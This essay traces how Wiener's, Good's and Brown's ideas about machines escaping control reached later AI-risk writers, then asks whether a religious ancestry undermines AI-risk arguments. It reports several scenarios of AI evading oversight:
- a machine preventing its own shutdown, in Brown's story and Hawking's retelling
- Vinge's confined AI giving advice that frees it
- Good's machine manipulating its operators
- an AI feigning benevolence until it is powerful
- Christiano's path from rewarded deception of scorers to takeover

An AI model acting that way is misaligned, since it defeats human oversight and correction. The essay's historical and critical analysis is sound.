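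Nobody in this story misuses technology, though Ascher put it under the theme that mankind will destroy itself by doing so. The computer does exactly what its customers want, and the surprise is that they were right about God. It has no mind or will and contributes only speed. Even that speed is modest by the standards of the press, since doing fifteen thousand years of work in a hundred days is a gain of about 55,000 times, while the Herald Tribune's hundred years in two hours is a gain of more than 400,000.

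In Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956), which Ascher doesn't list, the computer becomes the creator. In 2061 two technicians ask Multivac, a giant computer, whether anyone can reverse the increase of entropy, the disorder that Wiener had called evil. They want to settle a bet, but Multivac replies that it has insufficient data. Over the following ages people ask its successors and get the same reply. After the stars have burned out and the last human minds have merged with the machine, it goes on thinking until it finds the answer. Nobody is left to hear it, so the machine demonstrates it by saying, "Let there be light!"

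Asimov also has machines design better machines, three years before Good described this to IBM. But each later machine spends a million years or more gathering the data for its successor, so the machines improve steadily without an intelligence explosion. The machine stays helpful throughout, and Asimov presents its final act as a kindness. The plot would still work without Genesis, since a machine would still restart the universe, but the last line would lose its point.

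Hipple reprints Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954), a story less than a page long. An engineer solders the last connection in a circuit that joins the computers of ninety-six billion planets. His colleague asks the first question, whether there is a God. "Yes, now there is a God," the machine replies. The engineer leaps for the switch, and a bolt of lightning from a clear sky kills him and fuses the switch shut. The "Answer" in Ascher's bibliography is a different work, Hal Clement's 1947 story about using a computer to study the mind.

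Readers liked Brown's joke so much that others kept retelling it, including Clarke in a 1968 essay now hosted on organism.earth. Hipple expects that any surviving witnesses would soon have tried to appease the machine and perhaps worship it, but the story ends before anyone could. Brown describes only fear and an attempt to turn the machine off.

Brown's plot also raises a problem of control that does not depend on God. As soon as the newly switched-on machine has answered the question, it makes sure that nobody can disconnect it. Brown had already dealt with a reassurance that the Ithaca Journal offered seven years later. In an August 1961 editorial that Ascher quotes, the newspaper reminded readers who feared that machines might take over the world that "one can always pull out the plug".

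## What later writers on AI risk quoted and what they left out

In June 2014 the comedian John Oliver asked the physicist Stephen Hawking why a person couldn't beat a robot by unplugging it. Hawking replied with the plot of "Answer", which Fredric Brown had published sixty years earlier. According to the transcript of Last Week Tonight's *Stephen Hawking Extended Interview*, he told "a story" in which scientists build an intelligent computer and ask it whether there is a God. The computer answers "There is now", and lightning strikes the plug so that nobody can turn it off.

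Hawking did not name Brown, and he or somebody before him had changed the story. In Hawking's version, the lightning kills nobody and a plug replaces the switch, which suits Oliver's question better. The joke appears again in *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, published in 2018, after Hawking's death. In the lines that Shortform's *Top Quotes From Brief Answers to the Big Questions* reproduces, there is no lightning, and the computer itself "fused the plug". This is a little more realistic, since a computer cannot summon lightning but might conceivably protect its power supply.

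Hawking told a joke where he could have given an argument like the one Good made about the off switch in 1970, which Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, included in his timeline of early ideas about AI risk. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and recommend that they be well paid. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. This would not take a miracle, but the machine would need a good deal of influence over people, which a newly switched-on computer might not have.

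Oliver's programme is comedy, and Open Culture's *Stephen Hawking Shows His Funny Side in John Oliver's Series "Great Minds"* (2014) noted that Hawking was in on the joke. But Hawking also used the story in his book to explain why people could not just pull the plug. Chace, in *Favourite relevant SF short story*, reprinted Brown's text and credited him, so the story has reached people interested in AI both with and without its author's name.

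Hawking's worry about AI probably did not come from the story. A month before the interview, he and three other scientists had published an article in *The Independent* that credited Good with the idea of machines repeatedly improving their own design. Oliver read out the article's remark that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, but he stopped just before "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". Some people who quote Good's most famous sentence also leave out the condition at its end.

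### Vinge's use of Good

Vernor Vinge's early and influential 1993 essay, which also circulates as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, quotes Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion, including the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

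After an ellipsis, Vinge added part of a sentence from Good's conclusions, which predicts that the machine will be built within the twentieth century and again calls it the last invention people need make. Good did not repeat the condition there, so the quotation ends with the more confident version of his claim. Vinge also cut the end of that sentence, where Good gave the intelligence explosion as his reason.

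Vinge kept Good's condition but did not think anyone could meet it. He wrote that Good had captured the essence of the runaway without pursuing its most disturbing consequences, and that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He asked readers to imagine being locked up at home by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He argued that over a period of years the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. Vinge aimed this argument at proposals to confine a machine, but it also counts against Good's hope, because Good wanted the machine to advise people on how to control it.

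Vinge's essay omits both the sentence about survival and the *deus ex machina*, but it has religious language of its own. He imagined a universe "filled with benevolent gods" if machines could be made willing slaves, and admitted that he might wish to become one of the gods. Near the end he argued that minds able to merge and copy themselves would not fit ideas of good and evil based on separate selves. He then agreed with the physicist Freeman Dyson that God "is what mind becomes when it has passed beyond the scale of our comprehension". The remark gave Vinge a name for such minds, but his argument does not depend on it. Dyson's book *Infinite in All Directions* (1988) grew out of the Gifford Lectures, a Scottish series on natural theology. His God is something minds may grow into, unlike Good's, which people would build.

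Vinge's 32 sources include Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* but nothing by Wiener. Vinge cited *Dune* when he mentioned stories of laws against building "a machine in the likeness of the human mind". In the novel, this is a commandment in a future scripture, clearly modeled on the biblical ban on graven images. It follows a holy war against thinking machines called the Butlerian Jihad, whose name readers often take as a reference to Samuel Butler. Vinge turned the commandment into a law and asked only whether it would work. He thought it would not, because the advantages of automation are so great that a ban only ensures that someone else gets them first.

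Good gave much the same reason, international competition, in his 1998 note. Vinge's essay came out five years earlier, so if either man borrowed the idea from the other's published work, it was Good. But the idea was older than both texts. lukeprog found it in two works from 1966, Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus* and a work by Cade, who argued that any nation led by a superior machine would quickly dominate the world, so somebody was sure to build one. The Cold War had given everyone the example of an arms race, and of all the ideas in the record, this one is probably the most likely to have been reached by several people separately.

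Vinge also credited Good with a "Meta-Golden Rule", which few others have repeated. He paraphrased it as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." It extends Jesus's rule in the Sermon on the Mount, and it would give people a reason to hope for kindness from machines. Vinge clearly remembered hearing of it in the 1960s but could not find where Good had written it, and he asked his readers for help.

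### The Singularity Institute and the timeline

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) declared an interest in "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling". They dismissed as science fiction the idea that robots would rebel because they had come to resent their low status, as an ape might. They thought indifference more plausible than malice, since an AI might have other uses for the energy and materials that people need to survive.

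The paper opens with a paraphrase of Good in which machines become smart enough to make themselves smarter, whereas Good wrote about machines that design better machines. It leaves out his condition that the machine be docile, although most of the paper is about how to meet that condition. It also raises the problem of diminishing returns, which is absent from Good's paragraph.

Yudkowsky and his co-authors don't cite Wiener either, even where they come close to his ideas. They warned that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful enough to drop the pretence. Such an AI would be bluffing without malice, and would have fitted well into Wiener's discussion of the two devils. But Wiener took his account of bluffing from game theory, which Yudkowsky and his co-authors recommended for modelling AI risks. They could have reached the idea that way without reading about Augustine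 or the Manichaeans.

Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline is a better test, because his purpose was to find early sources. It stops at 1993 and quotes Good from 1959, 1970 and 1982, but only refers to his 1965 paper. It therefore includes Good's earlier demand that people give machines the aim of serving them, but omits the 1965 paper's hope that a docile machine will explain how to control it.

The timeline includes a version of Good's opening sentence, with "may" added, from Julius Lukasiewicz, who wrote in 1974 that "The survival of man may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Lukasiewicz went on to say that the machine might instead take over and make the human race "redundant", which is also Good's word. The passage in the timeline does not credit Good, but the wording is too close to Good's to be a coincidence. Muehlhauser included it as an early statement that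 people cannot predict what a superintelligence will do, and did not mention the resemblance.

A shared phrase is sometimes weaker evidence of borrowing. The timeline also quotes lectures from 1949 in which von Neumann said that above a "critical size" the building of automata by automata could become "explosive". Good used both "critical size" and "explosion" ten years later. But the lectures did not appear in print until 1966, and Turing had compared minds to atomic piles above and below critical size in his 1950 paper. Good might have heard about the lectures or remembered Turing's comparison. He might equally have thought of nuclear physics himself, as many people did in the 1950s.

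Wiener's absence from the timeline is more surprising. The entry on machines that follow orders with terrible results begins with Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands". Williamson's robots have instructions "to serve and obey and guard men from harm", so they interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. Muehlhauser then refers readers to Asimov, Minsky and Yudkowsky. He does not mention Wiener's article in *Science*, which seriously warned of the same danger thirteen years after the story.

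Some references are too brief to show what a writer took from earlier work. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) cites three of Good's papers in its first sentence as the source of the phrase "intelligence explosion". This shows that Muehlhauser and Helm knew of the papers, but not which of Good's claims they accepted.

### Barrat's complaint

In *Our Final Invention*, Barrat complained that people who quote Good's paragraph almost always leave out the opening sentence of the paper and the condition about docility. He is largely right about the opening sentence, but "almost always" seems too strong for the condition. Vinge had quoted the condition twenty years earlier. Bostrom quoted it the year after Barrat's book came out, and so did Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, an article about Bostrom's book. However, organism.earth's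 *All quotes from Irving John Good* includes the opening sentence, about survival, but ends its quotation of the paragraph before the condition. These few examples are not a random sample, and Barrat may have been thinking of the many shorter quotations in talks and on websites.

Barrat objects to leaving out the condition, but he first gives the quotation without it so that he can add the condition back a moment later. A computing page at Roanoke College, which names his book as its source, reproduced the shortened version.

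Virginia Tech's catalogue entry for Good's paper has the opposite gap. Its abstract contains the sentence about survival and the *deus ex machina* and mentions later machines designed by ultraintelligent ones, but it stops before the intelligence explosion and the condition. A reader who knows the paper only from this entry will think of it as a theory of the brain with a striking first line and a joke about God, neither of which Vinge or Bostrom quotes.

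Barrat brought the *deus ex machina* to readers interested in AI risk, but he quoted it from Good's 1998 note and did not mention that Good had written it in 1965. His readers could easily take it for a gloomy image from Good's old age.

Barrat's title also gave Good's phrase a new meaning. Good had written of the last invention that people *need* make. Barrat called his book *Our Final Invention*, and its subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, makes clear that he meant the last one people would live to make. The subtitle resembles Vinge's prediction that the human era would be ended. Barrat may have taken the words from Vinge, but "the end of an era" is too common a phrase for the resemblance to prove much.

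### Bostrom's endnote

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called Good perhaps the first person to state the essentials of an intelligence explosion. He quoted Good's paragraph, including the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He then wrote that the pioneers of AI had mostly not considered that their work might be risky, and that they "gave no lip service" to safety.

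Bostrom's endnote to this claim gives Wiener as the first exception. It quotes his 1960 warning in full, then cites the computer scientist Ed Fredkin, Good's papers of 1970 and 1982, and an essay by Marvin Minsky. It leaves out Turing and his radio talk about machines taking control. Anyone who skips the notes will think the pioneers said even less about the risks than they did.

The same note says that Good's 1982 paper foreshadows some of what Bostrom calls indirect normativity, which means giving a machine a description of how to find the right values instead of a list of them. Good wrote that philosophers had not solved their problems in 2,500 years, and that one approach was to build an ultraintelligent machine and then ask it. Bostrom discussed Yudkowsky's proposal that the machine should do what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together".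 Bostrom also stated a general principle that people should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely than theirs to be true.

This seems to develop the idea in Good's condition, but Bostrom wanted the machine's goal to include searching for the answer. The old difficulty remains, because a machine that knows the truth about ethics may not report it or act on it unless somebody has already given it a suitable goal.

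Bostrom advised deferring to a wiser being because its judgments were likely to be more accurate than ours. Believers may recognise this advice, though he did not ask anyone to worship the machine. He discussed religion mainly as something people disagree about. He imagined a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist who both accept Yudkowsky's proposal, each confident that better-informed people would agree with him.

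Bostrom deliberately avoided religious associations at least once. He dropped the word "singularity" because it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura" of techno-utopian ideas that were mostly irrelevant to his argument. He did not discuss Good's *deus ex machina* there, so we can only guess whether he left it out for the same reason.

### Russell and the purpose put into the machine

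Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has probably done more than anyone to make Wiener's 1960 warning familiar to AI researchers. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 technical paper he wrote with three colleagues, led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, opens with the warning. Wiener had written that if people cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire.

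The paper leaves out the middle of Wiener's sentence, which Bostrom's endnote quotes in full. In the omitted part, Wiener explained that people might be unable to interfere because the machine acts so quickly and irrevocably that they lack the data to step in before it has finished. Without this explanation, the warning also covers a slow machine that resists correction, which is closer to what worries Russell. The paper also has "interfere effectively" where Bostrom's note has "efficiently interfere". Such slips can help trace the quotation, because a later writer who uses Russell's wording probably copied it from him or from someone who had.

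In the quoted sentence, Wiener tells people to get the purpose right before they switch the machine on. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues instead proposed a mathematical model in which a person and a robot play a game. Both try to bring about what the person wants, but the robot does not know at first what that is and has to learn it, partly by watching. The two players are on the same side, unlike the creator and creature in Wiener's religious games, and the designers described them without referring to God or the Devil.

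In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell quoted from *God and Golem, Inc.*, the book in which Wiener wrote about God's game. In the quoted passage, Wiener says that people's impotence has often shielded them from the full effects of their folly. The passage concerns human purposes and is not religious. Russell must at least have noticed the book's title, so he is unlikely to have left out the religious material simply because he didn't know about it. He needed a clear statement of an engineering problem, which the Book of Job would not have given him.

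### Genies, Prometheus and the golem

In 2014, on the website Edge, Russell compared the problem of badly chosen objectives to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which people get exactly what they ask for, not what they want. Wiener had used a jinni and the apprentice to make the same point. Russell may have had Wiener in mind, but he almost certainly knew these stories from childhood.

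*Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's 2015 review of Bostrom's book, also compared a superintelligence to a genie in a bottle that does what people ask and not what they wish they had asked. Brundage took his modern example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, who suggested that an AI told to keep people safe and happy might entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Brundage did not cite Wiener, and his genie does not come directly from Wiener's tale of the fisherman, since the jinni in that tale threatens to kill the man who frees him. Jokes about foolish wishes are a likelier source.

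These images were already widely known when Wiener was writing. In October 1964 Burck opened his *Fortune* article with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein, and evidently expected business readers to recognise both. Turing and Wiener had both mentioned Prometheus, another familiar image. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) gave that name to a fictional AI that a team builds to be extraordinarily good at programming AI systems. The team have read and believe Good's argument, which Tegmark quotes, so the plot has a clear source in the 1960s, though the name is much older.

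The golem now appears in explanations of the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI to do what people intend. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the New 'Golem'?*, written about sixty years after Scholem's speech, Baroff says that golems sometimes caused trouble by taking instructions too literally. He compares this with an AI that does not understand what its users are *not* asking for. He also asks whether people could switch off such a system in time, as Rabbi Löw did with his golem.

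Baroff, a rabbi, named Scholem but not Wiener. The golem appears twice in Wiener's writing and is not literal-minded either time. The literal-minded golem may come from Yudel Rosenberg's 1909 collection, in which it fetches water until it floods the house. That episode closely resembles Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", so Baroff and Wiener were perhaps using the same old plot under different names. Baroff also made Scholem seem more solemn than he was by praising his foresight about a powerful and double-edged technology and leaving out his jokes about demonology and the machine's looks.

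### Two titles from 2025

In 2025, "the last invention" became the title of a podcast about the dangers of AI. The title omits Good's "need ever make" and his condition. It is much more ambiguous than his sentence, since it can mean the end of work or the end of the world, and the podcast benefits from that ambiguity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book of the same year *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is nearly the reverse of Good's opening sentence and equally blunt. Its pessimism resembles that of Good's 1998 note. Yudkowsky knew Good's argument by 2010, when he was one of the people who credited him. But hardly anyone saw the note before Barrat's book came out in 2013, and by then Yudkowsky had been warning about extinction for years.

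Yudkowsky and Soares also moved away from the literal-minded genie. In the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For", they argued that modern AI systems grow out of training and may end up with aims that nobody chose. Wiener had assumed that a machine would at least have the purpose people put into it. Another chapter title, "An Alchemy, Not a Science", may remind a reader of Wiener's sorcerers, but an alchemist does not understand what he is doing, whereas Wiener's sorcerer has real power and misuses it.

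### The links side by side

The table gives the most likely type of link in each case. "No link found" means none of the later passages discussed above repeats the image.

| Image or argument | Early source | Later use | Type of link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion, with the condition about docility | Good, 1965 | Vinge, Bostrom, Scientific American | Quotation |
| Human survival depends on the machine | Good, 1965 | Lukasiewicz, 1974 | Quotation, slightly altered and without credit |
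| *Deus ex machina* in man's image | Good, 1965 | Barrat, from the note of 1998 | Quotation |
| The purpose put into the machine | Wiener, 1960 | Bostrom's endnote; Russell and colleagues | Quotation |
| "There is now" | Brown, 1954 | Hawking, 2014 and 2018 | Quotation, altered and without credit |
| The genie who grants the wrong wish | Wiener, 1964 | Brundage | Shared source |
| The golem as a warning about machines | Scholem, 1965 | Baroff | Quotation of the computer's name; shared source for the warning |
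| Rivalry between nations makes the machine unstoppable | Jones and Cade, 1966 | Vinge, 1993; Good, 1998 | Probably reinvention |
| God's game with the Devil in the Book of Job | Wiener, 1964 | None | No link found |
| Simony and sorcery | Wiener, 1964 | None | No link found |

The last two rows concern the most religious parts of Wiener's book. He used Job to help explain God, and later writers on AI risk were not asking about God. The omission of simony is harder to explain, since many people still worry about companies and governments misusing powerful machines. But they can make that complaint without knowing what simony is, and most of their readers would not know either.

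A writer who quotes a passage knew it, but may not have got his opinion from it. Muehlhauser, for example, commenting as lukeprog under his own timeline, wrote that there had always been a remote chance of finding a good idea in the old literature that he had not met elsewhere, but that he had not found one. He must have learned the ideas somewhere else, perhaps from people who had read Good, and gone back to the early texts afterwards.

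Fame is another reason people get quoted. Bostrom introduced Good as the chief statistician in Turing's code-breaking team, an impressive credential that has no bearing on whether machines can design better machines. Vladimir Nesov, a reader of the timeline, thought it could show casual readers that publications on the subject went back many decades, which was useful to a small movement with an odd-sounding message. But prestige cannot be the whole explanation, because Bostrom also quoted Good's embarrassing 1976 prediction that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace" of ultraintelligence, and Muehlhauser said he hoped the history would reduce hero worship.

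Much of the discussion linking the early writers to the later ones was never printed. Muehlhauser recorded in his timeline that the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for future technology, started a mailing list in 1991 on which members proposed many of the ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. The members had agreed to keep the early messages private. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who read the timeline, found that the surviving archive went back to 1996 and that its website blocked search engines, so he posted a copy they could index.

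## Does a religious ancestry count against the arguments?

When later writers on AI risk quoted Wiener and Good, they mostly left out Wiener's Devil and Good's god, but an argument can have religious sources that its author never quotes. Several scholars think that talk about AI follows religious patterns whatever the speakers believe, and critics have used similar comparisons to dismiss it. But the scholars mostly write about people who look forward to powerful machines, so their work may not apply to people who fear such machines.

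### Noble and the immortal mind

The historian David F. Noble made the broadest claim. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), he argues that modern technology and Western Christianity developed together. *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*, an essay on the blog The Frailest Thing, quotes his insistence that he meant this "literally and historically". He was claiming more than that people feel awe at machines. His history starts around the year 1000, with monks and hopes of the millennium, and runs through Francis Bacon to the present. The book spends seven chapters on older history, then one each on atomic weapons, space exploration, artificial intelligence and genetic engineering.

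In his chapter on AI, "The Immortal Mind", Noble draws on what researchers said and wrote, and finds them fixated on a godlike intelligence without a body as a step towards living for ever. One researcher in artificial life declared himself God to the universes he created. Daniel Crevier, a historian of AI, argued that belief in survival after death is compatible with a mind that arises from physical processes. Noble asked why, if Christ was resurrected in a new body, a machine could not serve as one.

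The essay lists Turing, Claude Shannon and Marvin Minsky among the people in the chapter, but not Wiener or Good. Turing fits the thesis best in his youth. At about twenty, grieving for a school friend, he wrote that a spirit might find a new body after death. By 1950 he was treating much the same idea as a joke, recommending the transmigration of souls as a consolation to people who dreaded thinking machines. The early belief may have helped to interest him in minds, but none of his replies to the theological objection depends on it.

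Noble's account may also reverse cause and effect. Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles' "The Religion of Technology"* suggests that people were already interested in technology and then justified it in whatever terms their culture supplied. In a Christian culture, anyone who favoured an improvement had to show that religion approved, or others might suspect worldliness or even magic. A pious sentence in an inventor's preface fits both accounts equally well. To choose between them, a historian would need cases where the religious hope came first and changed what somebody built.

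### Geraci's apocalypse without God

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, makes a narrower claim that is easier to check. He argues in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular science books about AI follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, although nearly all the AI writers reject God. In the ancient texts, God will soon defeat evil and set up a new kingdom where people live forever in glorified bodies.

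Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, describe the modern version of apocalypticism as four beliefs: the world divides into mind and body, or machine and biology; people feel alienated because their bodies learn slowly and then die; a glorious new world of computation will end this alienation; and people will enter that world by uploading their minds into machines.

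Geraci's main texts are four books from 1988 to 2005 by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Good's intelligence explosion appears in the 2019 introduction only as an "early claim", beside Ulam's recollection of von Neumann. Good's idea also fits the four parts badly, because it doesn't require people to escape their bodies and he was unsure whether the machine's value would be positive.

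Moravec and Kurzweil do seem to have inherited one detail from the Book of Revelation, a future in two stages. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on earth for a thousand years before God destroys the old world and creates the New Jerusalem. Moravec and Kurzweil expect a technological paradise on earth, followed by the overthrow of biological life. Geraci sees an obvious influence here, but anyone who expects machines to serve people first and surpass them later will also predict two stages.

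Geraci supports his view that religion shapes technology by comparing the West with Japan. Shinto finds sacred power in objects as well as people, and Shinto priests performed rituals when robots arrived in some Japanese factories. In 1928 some people offered prayers to a golden automaton. These beliefs may explain why robots are more welcome in one country than in another, though Japan and America differ in many other ways. They have little bearing on what the robots will do. Geraci also separates the cultural question from the technical one, since he thinks the promises of uploading deserve study "whether or not they are plausible".

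### Hope, despair and the forging of gods

Beth Singler, an anthropologist, is the most relevant of these scholars to AI risk writing because she studied people who expect the worst. Her 2019 essay *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism* draws on online and in-person fieldwork among transhumanists and groups interested in superintelligence. She contrasts an optimistic transhumanist event with an online setting where people expected machines to dominate humanity. According to Geraci and Robinson's summary, she argues that anxiety is at the root of both the hope and the fear.

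That may well be right, but people would also be anxious if the danger were real. Singler's examples are from this century, so they can't show what motivated Wiener or Good.

Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, add that AI can be viewed as a millenarian project because machines equal to people always seem to be in the future. This describes Good's failed forecasts quite well. It fits AI itself less well, because AI has kept gaining abilities in the meantime, whereas nobody has observed partial progress toward a Second Coming.

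Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979) covers the early period best. It discusses cybernetics, Turing, von Neumann and the Dartmouth conference, and ends with a chapter called "Forging the Gods". McCorduck argues that modern AI is only the latest, though the most successful, instance of a long Western tradition of trying to make artificial minds. In a passage quoted in the essay on The Frailest Thing, she calls the enterprise "a god-like one" and describes the invention of gods as a reach for the transcendent.

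McCorduck interviewed many of the pioneers, and at least one of them did not see himself as trying to make a god. J. C. Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, an early theorem-proving program, with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. He told her in 1975 that he had seen AI as a way past the limits of operational research, which could handle only well-specified problems, and a person can want that without wanting to make a god.

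In *The Edge of Chaos*, McCorduck also traced two attitudes toward thinking machines to the ancient world. The "Hellenic" view welcomes them, like the golden tripods that serve food at banquets in Greek stories. The "Hebraic" view, connected with the ban on graven images, is that the idea is wicked. A passage that Brewminate reproduces concedes that the distinction is arbitrary. The pietists of the Rhineland certainly don't fit it well, because they tried to make golems to come closer to God.

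These accounts conflict. McCorduck traces enthusiasm for thinking machines to the Greeks and dread of them to the Hebrew Bible, while Noble and Geraci trace the enthusiasm to Christianity and Judaism. They may all be partly right, since these traditions are very large. But if the same heritage can explain both wanting thinking machines and dreading them, we can't use it to determine which attitude is mistaken.

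Modern closely examines the religious thought of the cyberneticists, including the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who thought that Wiener and von Neumann had changed metaphysics by changing physics. According to Modern, the brain replaced God as what prompted McCulloch and Wiener to talk about everlasting truths. This makes a stronger case for religious purposes in the 1940s to 1960s than anything in Geraci, but it concerns what cybernetics was supposed to do for religion and metaphysics. It doesn't explain why anyone would expect a machine to take control.

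### The charge of secular religion

Critics go beyond describing a belief's religious pattern and reject the belief itself. The theologian William Grassie, quoted by CTNS, a centre for theology and science, calls the Singularity movement "a kind of secular religion promoting its own apocalyptic and messianic vision" and describes it as science fiction as a social movement. That discussion criticizes Kurzweil's forecast that people will merge with superintelligent machines and expand their intelligence millions of times over. Grassie's description only partly fits warnings of catastrophe, because those warnings are not messianic.

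Thelot's essay *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), published by the Social Science Research Council, begins from the same dream of technology that frees people from their bodies, and cites Geraci. Thelot later compares fears of superintelligence with Gog and Magog, the enemies whose arrival leads to messianic redemption in Jewish thought. The comparison fits people who expect a crisis and then a golden age better than it fits Good's lemmings, for whom no golden age follows.

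Some belief in AI is religious. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* discusses Way of the Future, a church founded by the engineer Anthony Levandowski. It also treats Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong, as the centre of a larger community of belief. In it, a future AI punishes people who knew it was possible and did not help to build it. The punishment clearly resembles hell, and the reasoning clearly resembles Pascal's wager. But the basilisk gives people a reason to build the machine, while most people who warn about AI want them not to build it.

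Ian Bogost, a technology writer discussed in the Frailest Thing essay, proposed a test for this kind of talk: replace the word "algorithm" with "God" and ask whether the sense changes. "The algorithm decides what we see" keeps its sense, but "the algorithm sorts the names by date of birth" does not. The test catches vagueness well. Bogost complained that people talk about algorithms in a way that hides the people and machinery behind them, and one can agree with him and still think some algorithms are dangerous.

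### Kepler's two theories

The standard reply is that a claim's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Philosophers call the mistake of thinking otherwise the genetic fallacy.

Johannes Kepler's religious outlook, for example, led him to both a failure and a success in astronomy. He believed that God had designed the heavens by geometry, and he compared the sun to God the Father. In 1596 he wrongly proposed that God had spaced the six known planets by fitting the five regular solids between their spheres. He later found, correctly, that the planets move in ellipses. Both ideas came from a man looking for God's plan, so their origin could not show which was correct, but Tycho Brahe's observations could.

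If a religious ancestry discredits the fear that AI will end badly, it should equally discredit the confidence that technology will work out well. According to the Frailest Thing essay, the Enlightenment renamed Providence, Heaven and Grace as Progress, Utopia and Technology. Noble himself used his history as a warning. He concluded that "the technological pursuit of salvation has become a threat to our survival", a claim that could appear in a book on AI risk.

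Another reply is that similar problems produce similar stories. An asteroid that could destroy civilisation would come from the heavens and kill the just and the unjust alike, and at first only a few people with special knowledge might see it coming. This description sounds like Revelation, but astronomers would still calculate the asteroid's orbit. Because there are only so many ways for everything to end, any forecast of something powerful enough to end human history will share a good deal with religious forecasts of the end.

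Religious stories also vary so much that it is easy to find one that resembles a given warning. In Revelation the end is coming whatever people do. In the Book of Jonah the prophet announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, but the people repent and God spares the city. A critic can therefore liken a warning of certain doom to Revelation and a warning of avoidable doom to Jonah, and it would be hard to write a serious warning that resembled neither.

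### When the origin matters

A claim's origin does matter when the only reason to accept it is that somebody believes it. It is then fair to ask how that person came to believe it, and whether they would have believed it even if it were false.

Suppose a listener gives some danger a probability of 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, and then hears an expert warn about it. If such an expert would give the warning 80 per cent of the time when the danger is real and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't, the warning is four times as likely when the danger is real. The odds rise to 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31 per cent. Now suppose the listener learns that the expert comes from a culture where stories about the end of the world are popular, and would have given the warning 80 per cent of the time whether or not the danger was real. The warning is then no evidence either way, and the probability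 goes back to 10 per cent.

The listener's estimate of the danger doesn't fall below 10 per cent. Showing that a belief has a religious source can cancel the support that the believer's word gave it, but it isn't evidence that the belief is false. It also doesn't cancel other evidence, so if the listener has test results that are evidence of the danger, they count for as much as before.

Good gave no support for his claim that human survival depended on an ultraintelligent machine, so a religious ancestry could count against it. Anyone can check the steps of his argument that such a machine could design better machines, so its ancestry doesn't matter.

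### Christiano's warning without the apocalypse

Paul Christiano's recent warning is a good test because its outline is strongly apocalyptic. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he has just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. The organisers' page, the AI Safety Foundation's *AI alignment* (2026), lists the first lecture as "AI alignment: What's working and what's not", a title that would suit a talk to engineers.

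Christiano opened with what he called his most important sentence, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and are in charge, and anybody who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private person trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible. The passages Wells quotes contain no gods, devils or souls, so there is very little religious language to translate into secular terms. The question is whether the argument depends on its apocalyptic outline.

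Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports the core of the reasoning, which comes from how training rewards models. In plain steps it runs roughly like this:

1. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.
2. People, or programs they write, give the scores, and they can't see or judge everything a model does.
3. So some behaviour earns a high score although nobody would want it, including behaviour that misleads whoever gives the score.
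4. Training will strengthen that behaviour too.
5. As models become more capable, people get worse at noticing it and at stopping it.
6. A model capable enough to resist everyone could then keep control.

By Bogost's test, the argument's conclusion has a religious form but the reasons for it do not. "God will call the shots within three years" is recognisably a religious sentence, while "training rewards God for high scores" is nonsense.

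Geraci's features fit no better. The table compares them with Good's 1965 paper and with Christiano's reported remarks.

| Feature of Apocalyptic AI | Good, 1965 | Christiano, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People escape their bodies by uploading their minds | Not part of his argument | Not part of his argument |
| The change is coming soon | More likely than not by 2000 | High risk within three years |
| The change is inevitable | No, only probable | No, and he wants developers to slow down |
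| The change is good | Uncertain | No, "a terrible situation" |

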